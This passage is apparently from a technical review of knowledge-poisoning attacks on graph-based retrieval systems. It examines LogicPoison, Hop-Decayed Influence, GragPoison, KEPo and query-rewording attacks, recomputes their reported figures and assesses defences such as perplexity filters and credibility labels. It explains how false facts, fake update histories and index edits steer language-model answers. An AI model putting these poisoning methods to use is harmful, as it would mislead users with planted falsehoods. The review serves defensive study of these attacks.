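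A clearer test would swap the same names in the questions and the correct answers. If only the graph's labels had changed, accuracy should return to roughly its old level, except where the language model fails to use the unfamiliar facts. Any remaining loss would be a better estimate of the structural damage.

LogicPoison's higher success rate against plain retrieval also suggests that false statements account for most of the attack's effect. On HotpotQA, the rate was 92.0% against plain retrieval and 78.4% against Microsoft's GraphRAG, and it was higher against plain retrieval with all three datasets and all three models. When a language model judges the answers, however, the HotpotQA rates are 91.6% for plain retrieval and 92.2% for GraphRAG, and the attack is slightly more successful against GraphRAG in most comparisons. The two measures may differ because GraphRAG writes longer answers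 that mention the correct name without settling on it. By either measure, the attack can succeed without a graph.

### How many answers were wrong without an attack?

Xiao and colleagues count answers that were already wrong as successful attacks, and they don't report how often each system fails on clean text. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports this rate for three of the four systems, with the same datasets, scoring rule and language model (GPT-4o-mini). It uses a different retrieval model and retrieves five passages instead of ten, so the comparison is rough. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers without an attack, taken from *LinearRAG*, then the percentage under LogicPoison.

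| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain retrieval | 44.3 → 92.0 | 51.4 → 90.0 | 73.9 → 99.2 |
| GFM-RAG | 37.3 → 81.0 | 33.2 → 71.6 | 70.1 → 92.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 37.1 → 73.6 | 37.3 → 82.8 | 69.0 → 90.2 |

Whether MuSiQue is more vulnerable than HotpotQA depends on how the attack's effect is measured. Xiao and colleagues take the high rates on MuSiQue as evidence that the attack is especially strong against questions that need more reasoning. But these systems fail on about 70% of MuSiQue questions even without the attack, which adds only 21 to 25 percentage points, compared with 36 to 48 on HotpotQA. Measured as a share of the answers that were correct before the attack, it eliminates 68% to 97% on MuSiQue and 58% to 86% on HotpotQA.

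The paper by Xiao and colleagues also gives indirect evidence of how often its systems failed without an attack. One of the weaker attacks they tested adds a copy of the question to the text, which can hardly improve the answers. With GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA, this attack was scored as successful 18.8% of the time on both GraphRAG and GFM-RAG. If the scoring rule was the same, the systems probably failed on no more than about 19% of these questions without an attack, well below the 33% that *LinearRAG* reports for GFM-RAG. LogicPoison would then have added about 53 percentage points to GFM-RAG's failure rate instead of 38, and about 60 to GraphRAG's.

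*LinearRAG* reports that GPT-4o-mini answers 38.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents at all. Under LogicPoison, it answers 8.0% correctly with plain retrieval, 19.0% with GFM-RAG and 26.4% with HippoRAG 2, so it would do better without the poisoned documents. The drop would make sense if false evidence overrides what the model already knows. Missing evidence could have a similar effect if the system tells the model to rely only on retrieved evidence, as Xiao and colleagues say these systems do.

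### Frequent names against names in the questions

Xiao and colleagues ran each half of the attack separately on 2WikiMultiHopQA to see whether frequent entities make better targets. The percentages below count an attack as successful only if the correct answer is missing.

| System | Model | Frequent names only | Names from questions only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
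| GraphRAG | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 70.0 | 78.8 |
| GraphRAG | Qwen-3-32B | 74.0 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| GFM-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 68.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| GFM-RAG | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4 | 60.6 | 74.2 |
| GFM-RAG | Qwen-3-32B | 69.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 |

Exchanging frequent names worked better in every row, and also when a language model judged the answers. The attack had no access to the questions, which makes this result the strongest evidence in either paper that an attacker can do a lot of harm by choosing frequently mentioned entities.

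But the two halves didn't have the same budget, because frequent names appear in more documents and exchanging one of them changes more text. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many mentions each half replaced, and they didn't test randomly chosen names with the same amount of text changed. *Hop-Decayed Influence* does compare attacks at equal budgets, but it compares kinds of edits rather than central and ordinary targets. With 0.1% of the structures in GraphRAG's index changed on HotpotQA, structural edits succeeded 91.7% of the time and edits to meaning 48.5%.

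Attacking frequent names may also be effective because they are likely to include many answers, regardless of how connected they are. Under a consistent exchange, a question fails when the name of its answer changes. The answer to a question about someone's nationality or country of birth, for example, will often be one of the most common names in the collection. If this explains the result, an attacker should look for common answers. Some of those will be hubs, but a hub that only connects other facts would be a poor target.

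The question-based half of the attack mostly changes the names where chains begin, not the bridges between facts, which are more useful to change according to the formula above. This is because the attack instructs the language model to use only the question's wording and not to fill in real names. The *Gaby* example obscures this limitation. The question doesn't name Mandoki, so the model can describe him only as the film's director, and the attack discards phrases that don't occur in the text. His name could get onto the list only by being frequent or by appearing in another question.

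The 5% threshold is meant to capture the graph's hubs, but Xiao and colleagues chose it by testing different values on plain retrieval, which uses no graph, because repeated tests on graph-based systems cost too much. The average success rate in those tests rose from 86.6% at the lowest threshold to 92.8% at the highest, with little gain beyond 5%.

### Filters that read the text

Both papers tested defences that look for suspicious writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and a high value can reveal clumsy or machine-generated text. Xiao and colleagues compared the perplexity of 500 clean texts with that of 500 texts in which they had swapped names. The area under the curve was 0.57, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned text had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They name only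 a tokeniser, the software that divides text into units, so it's unclear which language model they used.

A sentence that credits a film to the wrong director is as fluent as the original, which explains most of this result. The same reasoning applies to the targeted attack in Wen and colleagues, where GPT-4o writes the new passages. Wen and colleagues tested two defences, a perplexity filter based on GPT-2 and a language model given a few examples of clean and poisoned text. The filter caught 6% of the poisoned passages in the targeted attack and 4% in the untargeted attack, while the language model caught 12% and 10%. Most of the passages they flagged were clean.

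Wen and colleagues also tested a defence that compares the meaning of each passage with that of the original. It caught 6% of the passages changed by the untargeted attack, because a few altered words hardly affect the overall meaning of a long passage. The defence also requires a copy of the original text, and anyone who has one can find every changed word with an ordinary file comparison.

Rewording the question didn't help either. Xiao and colleagues generated five versions of each question and found that LogicPoison's judged success rate fell by at most one point, from 95.6% to 94.6% for GraphRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Rewording can defeat attacks that depend on a question's exact phrasing, but here the reworded questions still name the same entities, and the facts attached to those entities are still false. Neither paper tested checking individual statements against an independent source,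 which could catch a false film credit even if it reads naturally.

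## Attacks on connecting links and on nodes near many questions

If an attacker knows what people will ask, the best targets are the facts those questions depend on. These facts may concern entities with few connections rather than hubs, like x in the earlier graph of two cities.

Answers seem to depend on a handful of facts. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six language models 125 questions about Wikidata, each with 50 triples that included the chain leading to the answer. Replacing the triples outside the chain with ones from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003. Replacing all 50 cut F1 from 0.627 to 0.231, and from 0.579 to 0.005 when the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts. Most chains had four hops or fewer, so an attacker would have to break only a few links. But Canedo built the prompts from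 chains already known to be correct, without a retriever, so the experiment doesn't measure how edits elsewhere in a graph affect what a system retrieves.

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the edges from the small graph supplied with each of 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems on the reduced graphs. Removing edges at or near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 12.1 points for random edges. Removing edges around the entities named in the question lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points, and five systems improved.

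Part of this contrast comes from the rules for choosing edges. Removing every edge at the answer also removes its name from the prompt, so a wrong answer is very likely. The rule for the question's entities never removes an edge that touches the answer, and it can run out of edges before it has used the whole budget. The advantage of removing edges near the answer rather than at random shrank from 14.2 points in the smallest graphs to 4.5 in the largest, perhaps because larger graphs had other routes to the answer.

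Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, added false relations and removed links, either within two hops of a question's entities or across the question's whole graph. Existing systems generally lost accuracy faster when the faults were near the question. Ma and colleagues' own system, which goes back to the source text when the evidence in the graph is weak, lost hardly any accuracy. None of these three studies compares well-connected entities with others at the same distance from the question, so hubs near the question could still be the best targets.

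### Rewording the question and cutting links

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, combined an attack on the question with an attack on the graph. They tested three levels of access:

| Name | What the attacker can use | What the attacker changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BB Query | the ranking of retrieved text chunks | words in the question |
| WB Query | the retriever's gradients, which show how each word affects the ranking | words in the question |
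| Graph-aware WB | the gradients and the triples retrieved for the question | words in the question and 5% of those triples |

Most of the tests used KG2RAG, a system that finds the ten text chunks most similar to the question, collects the triples extracted from them, and follows the graph to more chunks. It then reranks the candidates and gives the language model at most ten.

The attacks on the question try to push the original ten chunks down the ranking. Their objective gives half its weight to the chunk that ranked first and a quarter to the second. BB Query tries synonyms one word at a time and keeps a replacement if it pushes the original chunks down and the new question is still similar enough in meaning to the original. WB Query uses the gradients to choose replacements.

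It isn't obvious who could carry out the attack on the question. Tang and colleagues describe the BB Query attacker as an outside user, but someone who rewords their own question spoils only their own answer. To harm other users, the attacker would have to change those users' questions before they reach the retriever. Graph-aware WB also needs an insider, or a compromised component that handles the graph for each question.

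### What counts as a bridge

Tang and colleagues call a triple a bridge triple if it connects the central entities of two documents. If $\mathcal{E}_{\text{docs}}$ is the set of these central entities, a triple $(h, r, t)$ between two different entities qualifies when

$$h \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{docs}} \quad \text{and} \quad t \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{docs}}.$$

Under this definition, whether a triple in the graph of H and K qualifies depends entirely on which documents exist. It doesn't matter whether another route joins the two entities, or how many edges they have. If only the two cities have documents of their own, no triple qualifies, because every edge joins a city to a person. If x has one as well, the edges from x to H and K qualify, and they are the only connection between the two halves. If a also has one, the edge between a and H qualifies too, although cutting it would separate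 only a from the rest.

The attack deletes $\lfloor 0.05\,n \rfloor$ of the $n$ triples in the retrieved graph, so it deletes nothing when a question's graph has fewer than 20 triples. It deletes bridge triples first and, if there are too few, adds random ones, so part of what the paper calls bridge deletion may be random deletion.

### What the deletion adds

Tang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, with one retriever (BGE) and one language model (LLaMA3-8B). Deleting bridge triples without changing the question lowered answer F1 from 0.558 to 0.528. Evidence F1, which compares the retrieved supporting sentences with the ones the question needs, fell from 0.383 to 0.370. Deleting the same number of random triples gave an answer F1 of 0.553 and an evidence F1 of 0.384.

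With this many questions, a loss of 0.03 is too large to be sampling error. Random deletion was just as harmless elsewhere, changing answer F1 by between −0.5 and +1.6 points on a 100-point scale across 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and model.

The deletion did far more damage to retrieval after BB Query had changed the question:

| Question | Evidence F1, graph intact | Evidence F1, bridges deleted | Loss |
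| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.383 | 0.370 | 0.013 |
| Altered by BB Query | 0.379 | 0.313 | 0.066 |
| Altered by WB Query | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.017 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally helps the system recover from a bad first retrieval. Suppose someone asks how a is connected to e, and the altered question brings up passages about a and H but none about K or e. The system can still find the rest by following the links through x, unless the attacker has cut one of them. With the original question, the first retrieval may find both ends of the chain, so the links matter less. This could also explain the last row of the table, since a stronger attack on the question leaves the system with less to start from when it uses the graph to recover.

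However, the explanation relies heavily on one unusual case. BB Query barely changed evidence F1 with this retriever and model, but it lowered the score by 2.6 to 4.9 points in the other 17 combinations. If the graph were good at recovering evidence after a mild change to the question, it should have done so in more of them. Tang and colleagues report results for BB Query together with bridge deletion only for the case where recovery seemed to work. KG2RAG also retrieved only 1.8 chunks per question on average in this test, so it had little evidence to spare. A system that retrieves more might lose less from the same deletions.

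Deleting links also causes only a small part of the damage in the full attack. With LLaMA3-8B, average answer F1 fell from 30.8 to 14.7 when WB Query altered the question, and to 13.9 when the attack also deleted bridges. The deletion lowered evidence F1 in all 18 combinations, by about two points on average, but answer F1 rose slightly in one of them.

The results were similar when Tang and colleagues selected evidence with personalised PageRank or with communities instead. In these tests, adding the deletion to WB Query lowered evidence F1 by about one point and answer F1 by 0.6 to 1.1 points. When they varied the share of triples deleted, bridge deletion did more harm than random deletion of the same share, but the effect levelled off as the share grew. Each question's graph has few bridges, so most of the extra deletions were probably random.

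### Bridges compared with hubs

These experiments show that bridge triples are better targets than random triples, but they don't compare bridges with hubs. The two may overlap considerably. A document's central entity probably appears in many of the triples extracted from that document, so a bridge triple often joins two locally well-connected entities. A fairer test would delete the same number of triples at the highest-degree entities and report separately on bridges whose endpoints have few edges.

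In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) looked at degree more directly. They built a medical knowledge graph of about 53,000 entities, found the shortest path between the entities in each multiple-choice question, and removed parts of the path one at a time. The nodes whose removal changed the answer were most often those with the highest or lowest degree on the path. The edges whose removal changed the answer were slightly more likely to have high betweenness.

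Short paths alone would produce some of this pattern. On a path of three nodes with different degrees, two must have either the highest or the lowest degree, and on a path of two nodes, both do. The samples were also small, with 128 examples from one test set and 37 from the other. A changed answer also isn't necessarily wrong. In the paper's example, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because missing kidneys left too little fluid in the womb, and the question asks what to call this pattern. The system first answered "an association", but without the path's middle node it chose "a sequence", which is correct.

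Some evidence also suggests that bridges are not the most effective targets. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, asked three language models to propose solutions to battery science problems and gave them 15 to 18 triples per problem. Removing bridges, the triples that join major parts of the graph, changed the proposals less than removing random or peripheral triples. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average change in meaning was 0.075 for bridges, 0.094 for random triples and 0.103 for peripheral ones.

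Choosing triples by centrality didn't help either. Sourav and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B only four triples. When the four were chosen at random, the model's proposals mentioned 61% of the entities that appear as objects in the full graph's triples. The figure fell to between 51% and 54% when they were chosen by degree, betweenness or PageRank.

In this experiment the models received all the selected triples at once, so no retriever had to follow a link to find the next fact. This means the experiment did not test the role that Tang and colleagues attribute to bridges. The task was also open-ended, with no single correct answer. Bridges may therefore still be important for retrieval, but the results suggest that they have no special importance once the facts are in the prompt.

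### Scoring nodes by their distance from many questions

Cutting links in the graph retrieved for one question harms only that question. Park and colleagues instead look for nodes that could affect many questions at once. Their attack, Hop-Decayed Influence (HDI), starts from a sample of the questions people are likely to ask. It finds the entities in each question and gives every node $v$ in the graph the score

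$$I(v) = \sum_{q \in Q} \; \sum_{s \in \text{Seeds}(q)} \lambda^{d(s,v)},$$

where $Q$ is the sample, $\text{Seeds}(q)$ is the set of entities in question $q$, and $d(s,v)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Park and colleagues used, an entity in a question gets 1 point, its neighbours get 0.5, their neighbours get 0.25, and so on up to four steps. The attacker then targets the nodes with the highest totals.

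The next table gives the scores in the graph of H and K for three samples of questions. One sample has a question about each of the seven people, another has one question about e and one about f, and the last has only the question of how a is connected to e.

| Node | Degree | Each person | e and f | How is a connected to e? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| x | 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
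| K | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| a | 1 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| b, c, d (each) | 1 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| e | 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| f | 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

The largest hub ranks first when the questions cover everyone equally, but H has one of the lowest scores when they concern only e and f. This dependence on the questions is the method's main attraction. It is also consistent with the earlier limit for personalised PageRank, which depends on how much weight the edited nodes have for a particular question.

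But HDI measures only how close a node is to the questions' entities, and the closest nodes may not be needed to answer a question. In the last column, x has the lowest score of the five nodes on the path from a to e, although removing it would break the path. If two entities are $D$ steps apart, a node on the path between them that is $d$ steps from one end scores $\lambda^d + \lambda^{D-d}$, which is smallest in the middle. If node d had also lived in K, there would be a second route through d and x would be dispensable, but its score would still be 0.50. HDI is therefore a poor way to find bridges in long chains.

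The scoring also favors entities named in the questions, because each gets a full point every time it appears. A node that no question mentions can outrank them only if it is close to several of them. Some of the top targets may therefore just be the entities that people ask about most often.

### Changing stored summaries, links and scores

After choosing target nodes, the attacker changes the index instead of the source text. Park and colleagues describe three versions of this attack. The first inserts false associations into the targets' stored summaries. The second adds links from the targets to entities with very different meanings, so that the retriever follows false paths. The third changes stored scores, lowering the highest ones and raising those of middle-ranked nodes to the maximum.

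The attacker needs write access to the finished index, which an insider or someone who has broken into the database might have. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the original documents, rerun the indexing or control the retriever. They point out that GraphRAG systems often store summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, without checking whether anyone has altered them. Rebuilding the index from clean documents would presumably undo the attack.

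They tested 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and reported the most successful version for each combination of system and dataset. PoisonedRAG and GragPoison, an attack by Liang and colleagues that plants competing relations, served as comparisons:

| System and questions | Best version | HDI | GragPoison | PoisonedRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | links | 91.69% | 85.64% | 80.69% |
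| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | links | 88.17% | 88.68% | 80.42% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | links | 88.24% | 86.28% | 81.49% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | scores | 94.44% | 87.24% | 85.89% |

HDI succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, though GragPoison did slightly better in one test. The comparison favours HDI because it uses the best of several HDI versions, chosen after the results were known, and because HDI has direct access to the index, whereas the other attacks work by adding text.

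More than 99% of the time, HDI also evaded defences that look for unusual wording. But in all four tests, the version of HDI used changed links or scores, so these defences had little or no altered wording to find. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are poorly suited to detecting these changes.

### Figures that don't add up

Park and colleagues say that each change to the index affects several questions. They measure this by dividing the number of questions whose responses changed by the number of changes, and call the result the Schema Leverage Ratio. Multiplying the ratio by the number of changes should therefore give the number of affected questions:

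| System and questions | Changes | Share of the index's structures | Leverage | Implied questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 300 | 4.74% | 4.57 | 1,371 |
| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 450 | 4.82% | 3.41 | 1,535 |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | 330 | 0.075% | 5.80 | 1,914 |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49 | 0.016% | 6.00 | 294 |

Three of the four results exceed the 1,000 questions in each sample. With 300 changes and 1,000 questions, the ratio can't be higher than 3.33 if each question is counted once. Park and colleagues may have counted a question again for every change that affected it, in which case the ratio doesn't measure how many different questions an attacker can reach.

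The size of the attack is also unclear. For GraphRAG on HotpotQA, the paper reports a 91.69% success rate in two places, but one says the attack changed 300 of 6,328 structures (4.74%) and the other says it changed 0.1%, which would be about six. The smallest setting in the experiments, 0.001%, would be less than a tenth of one structure. The earlier comparison between structural edits and edits to meaning is uncertain for the same reason, since both may have used about 300 changes instead of six.

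The success rates also can't be shares of all 1,000 questions, because dividing a whole number by 1,000 never gives 91.69% or 94.44%. Park and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system answered correctly beforehand, so they probably divided by the number of questions it had got right, which they don't report. For HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two of the rates, 94.44% and 88.89%, match 17 and 16 successes out of 18, so the unreported number may have been a multiple of 18 and could have been quite small.

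### Whether the choice of nodes made a difference

The experiments vary how much and what kind of structure the attacker changes, but not how the attacker chooses the nodes. They include no comparison with attacks on random nodes or the nodes of highest degree, so the high success rates could come from access to the index rather than from the scoring rule. It is also unclear whether the score attack, which had the most successful result, uses HDI. Its printed formula selects the nodes with the highest stored scores without using HDI, although according to the general description of the method, every version acts on HDI's targets.

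HDI may also choose many of the same nodes as degree. If the sample mentions every entity equally often, HDI ranks nodes almost exactly as the older measure decay centrality, which adds up $\lambda^{d}$ over all the other nodes. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) notes that decay centrality becomes proportional to degree as $\lambda$ approaches zero. *On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) found in simulations that, in the vast majority of networks, the node with the highest decay centrality also has the highest degree when $\lambda$ is below some threshold and the highest closeness when it is above. So unless the questions concentrate on one part of the graph, an attacker might do about as well by choosing hubs.

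*Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, by Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, compares rules for choosing targets, though not in question answering. Each attack deleted up to five of a chosen node's edges to push it down a search ranking, in two citation networks and a product network. One simple rule deleted edges to the neighbours with the lowest degree, and another deleted edges to the neighbours with the highest personalised PageRank. The low-degree rule did more damage in 28 of 30 comparisons.

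The low-degree and PageRank rules both did worse every time than a rule that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the measured effects of individual deletions. On the PubMed citation network, with five deletions and one of the two ranking models, the trained rule scored 76.8 on their measure of how far the target fell. The low-degree rule scored 27.6, the PageRank rule 21.1 and random deletion 13.7. This supports the idea that a target's surroundings matter more than a fixed centrality score, and that neighbours with few edges can be the ones to cut. But these rankings came from neural networks that combine information from neighbouring nodes, and systems that search a knowledge graph for facts may respond differently. The trained rule also needs many measurements of how the ranking reacts to deletions, which an outside attacker may be unable to collect.

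## Attacks that add false facts and new well-connected nodes

Many attackers can't edit or delete a system's existing data, but they can add to it, for example by publishing a web page that the system later indexes. The true facts remain, so the false ones must compete with them for space in the language model's input.

In the earlier graph, H is a city with five residents. An attacker can alter H by changing facts already in the graph, for instance by swapping its name with K's. An attacker can also attach a false fact to H, such as a sixth resident, without changing the existing facts. To make a planted node central, the attacker invents a new city, J, and adds enough false facts about it to give it as many edges as H. The attacks below attach false facts to existing nodes, make planted nodes central, or do both.

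### A false fact with supporting facts

GragPoison, Liang and colleagues' attack on graph-based retrieval, targets facts that several questions share. For example, questions about how to detect the Stuxnet malware and how to mitigate it both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses. The attacker has a list of target questions but can't see the graph, so they use a language model to break each question into steps and guess the relations involved. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until none are left. On MuSiQue, each chosen relation covered 3.4 questions on average. Because relations are chosen by how many questions share them, a chosen relation may well join two entities with few edges.

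For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a false, competing one from the same starting entity to a different entity of the same type. The language model might reject a bare contradiction, so the attacker writes that the old fact stopped being true on a certain date and gives a reason. The attacker then adds five supporting entities and links each to both ends of the false relation.

The attacker uses the supporting entities to exploit how GraphRAG's local mode ranks relations. The system first selects the entities whose descriptions best match the question. It ranks relations between two selected entities above relations with only one, and orders each group by the degrees of the relations' endpoints. Suppose a question asks where a has lived, the attacker plants the claim that a has lived in J, and the system selects a, H and J.

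| Supporting entities | Degree of J | Combined degree, a and H (true) | Combined degree, a and J (false) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

With five supporting entities, the false relation ranks first. If H had 40 residents, the attacker would need at least 40 supporting entities, so a true fact about a large hub should be harder to outrank this way.

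The graphs in the experiments were very sparse, so five supporting entities were enough to give a new entity far more connections than average. The geography graph had 2,744 entities but only 599 relations, so more than half of its entities had no relations. Across the four test graphs, the average degree was between 0.4 and 1.5, while a new entity with one competing relation and five supporting ones has a degree of 6. In the DBpedia network described earlier, a degree of 6 would be about average.

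### How often GragPoison succeeded

The table gives success rates in percent, counting any wrong answer as a success. GPT-4o wrote the planted text for the attacks on GraphRAG.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG | GragPoison on LightRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
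| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Computer security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 | 94.7 |

PoisonedRAG did worse against GraphRAG than against plain retrieval on all four sets. GragPoison, which was built to attack graph-based retrieval, had success rates against GraphRAG within about six points of PoisonedRAG's against plain retrieval. These results therefore don't suggest that graph-based retrieval is much more vulnerable than plain retrieval.

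The test questions favoured GragPoison. Liang and colleagues wrote each one by picking a random entity in GraphRAG's own graph, following two relations from it, and asking about the entity they reached. Every question therefore matched a path in the graph, but real users' questions often won't.

The attack was also large compared with the graphs. The attacker had roughly 90 relations to target in MuSiQue, given about 300 questions and 3.4 questions per relation. For each target, the attack adds a competing relation and ten supporting ones, so it may have added nearly 1,000 relations to a graph that had 823. One answer quoted in the paper cites relation number 2285 in the medical graph, which had 1,683 relations before the attack. The attack still planted less text than PoisonedRAG. On the geography questions, it used 105 tokens (word pieces) per question instead of 154, about a third less,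 although the paper's introduction gives the reduction as 68%.

Liang and colleagues also report results for a version that aims for a particular wrong answer. GragPoison's success rates barely change, at 73.8% to 95.0%. PoisonedRAG's rates are identical to the decimal in both tests on all four sets, which could only happen if every wrong answer it caused was the one the attacker wanted. Perhaps the paper reuses one set of figures for both tests.

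### Did higher degree cause the success?

Success rose by 40 to 60 percentage points when the attacker used three supporting relations instead of none. Going from five to ten added only about one point. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to the planted entity's higher degree and to more selected entities in its community. They don't report the degree of any planted entity or of the true entity it competes with.

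Another explanation is that the supporting entities complete a false path to an answer. A question about detecting Stuxnet takes two steps, from the malware to its technique and from the technique to a detection method. If the attacker plants only a false technique, the system may have no false detection method to give as an answer. The supporting entities are detection methods, so they supply that answer as well as raising the planted node's degree. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the planted entity the same number of edges to things unrelated to the question. Simple repetition probably isn't the cause, because duplicating the planted text barely helped.

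Planted text can also reach the model without a high-ranking relation. In the experiments, GraphRAG reserved half of the retrieved material for passages of source text, which the model reads verbatim.

The attack also worked much better when the false fact was more believable. Leaving out the date reduced the attack's success by 18.3 points on average, compared with 11.6 for the reason for the change and 7.0 for the statement that the old fact no longer holds. None of these details gives the planted entity more edges. Letting the attacker see the true path for each question added only 2 to 8 points when GPT-4o wrote the text, so hiding the graph gives little protection against this attack.

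### Defences against GragPoison

Four of the five defences in the paper did little. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success by at most 2.9 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Generating three answers and checking whether their reasoning agreed stopped about 10% of the attacks on geography and medicine, but was ineffective on computer security. A perplexity filter performed close to chance at detecting planted text written by GPT-4o. When the smaller Llama 3.1-8B wrote the text, the filter caught 80% of the planted passages only by also flagging 60% of the clean ones.

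The fifth defence was a credibility label, a sentence that Liang and colleagues added to each passage to rate its trustworthiness. Clean passages were rated 5 out of 5 and questionable ones 3 out of 5. On MuSiQue, attack success fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

This is a best case because the researchers assigned the scores themselves and knew which passages they had planted. A real system would have to work out the scores from provenance, the record of where each passage came from. A false edit to a Wikipedia page would probably get the same score as the true text around it. Nearly half of the attacks succeeded even with the labels. The paper doesn't report whether the labels affected answers to questions that the attacks didn't target.

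### False facts as later developments

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on a cover story for the false fact. The attacker asks the system the target question, notes its usual answer, and finds or guesses a date for the facts in it. A language model then writes a short history with an invented background, the true fact, an account of how opinion changed, and finally the false fact as the latest finding. The true fact connects the planted material to the existing graph, and the dates make the system's model more likely to treat the false fact as an update.

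Chen and colleagues justify this design with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text $Y$ is to someone who has just read $X$:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. A direct contradiction of a true fact is surprising and so has a high perplexity. They show that a gradual transition lowers it, and argue that the false fact then fits into the graph more easily.

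Part of that reduction comes from length alone. Suppose the transition is as long as the false fact and just as improbable, but the false fact is certain to follow it. The combined text then has the same probability as the false fact alone, spread over twice as many tokens, so a perplexity of 20 falls to its square root, about 4.5. The paper reports no measured perplexities, and the systems it attacks don't use perplexity to rank what they retrieve.

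The next table gives average attack success rates in percent on MuSiQue and two other question sets, on stories and on cancer guidelines. An attack counted as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's claim without contradicting it elsewhere. "Global" is the mode for broad questions, and the GraphRAG rows come from a simplified version of Microsoft's software.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo with links |
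| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, global | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| GraphRAG, local | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

KEPo was the most successful attack on every graph-based system, though every attack did at least as well against plain retrieval as KEPo did against these systems. Some of KEPo's successes were on questions that the system would have got wrong without the attack. Against GraphRAG's local mode, its success rate was 72.2% over all questions and 63.1% over those the system had answered correctly before the attack.

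GragPoison did no better on average than CorruptRAG, a text attack that does not use the graph. The comparison may be unfair to GragPoison, because Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from its paper and used one planted text per question, whereas the original used eight per relation. They also lengthened CorruptRAG's texts to 100 words. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis that compares text and graph poisoning under matched conditions, notes that each graph attack otherwise has its own test setup and rule for success.

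### What links between planted texts add

When there are several target questions, KEPo can also link the planted texts to each other. It pairs texts whose false answers are similar and extracts a small graph from each one. It then finds the highest-degree node in each graph and uses a language model to invent relations between these nodes. Chen and colleagues expect the planted material to form one large community that ranks higher in retrieval.

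This attack calculates degree only within the attacker's own planted text. The paper doesn't measure how central the planted nodes become in the victim's graph or compare linking central nodes with linking random ones.

The links raised average attack success by only 0.9 to 1.8 points on the graph-based systems. They raised it by 1.0 point on plain retrieval, which has no graph, so much of the gain may come from the extra text. Linking more than five texts brought little further improvement, and success dropped slightly at eight.

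The invented history contributed far more to KEPo's success than the links did. On the story questions, removing the links lowered KEPo's success rate against LightRAG's local mode by 1.8 points, to 63.3%. Removing the invented background and the transition to the false fact lowered it to 36.6%.

An attack can also succeed when the planted text doesn't rank first. On the medical questions, the planted text was LightRAG's top local result only 4.9% of the time and among the top ten 69.1% of the time, yet 57.4% of the attacks succeeded. Presumably the model often based its answer on the planted text, despite its lower rank, because it seemed more recent.

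Chen and colleagues tried three defences against KEPo: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages. None lowered the attack's success by more than 0.6 points. Two of the three are meant to counter hidden commands, but KEPo's text reads like an ordinary report.

### Completing a false path in a curated graph

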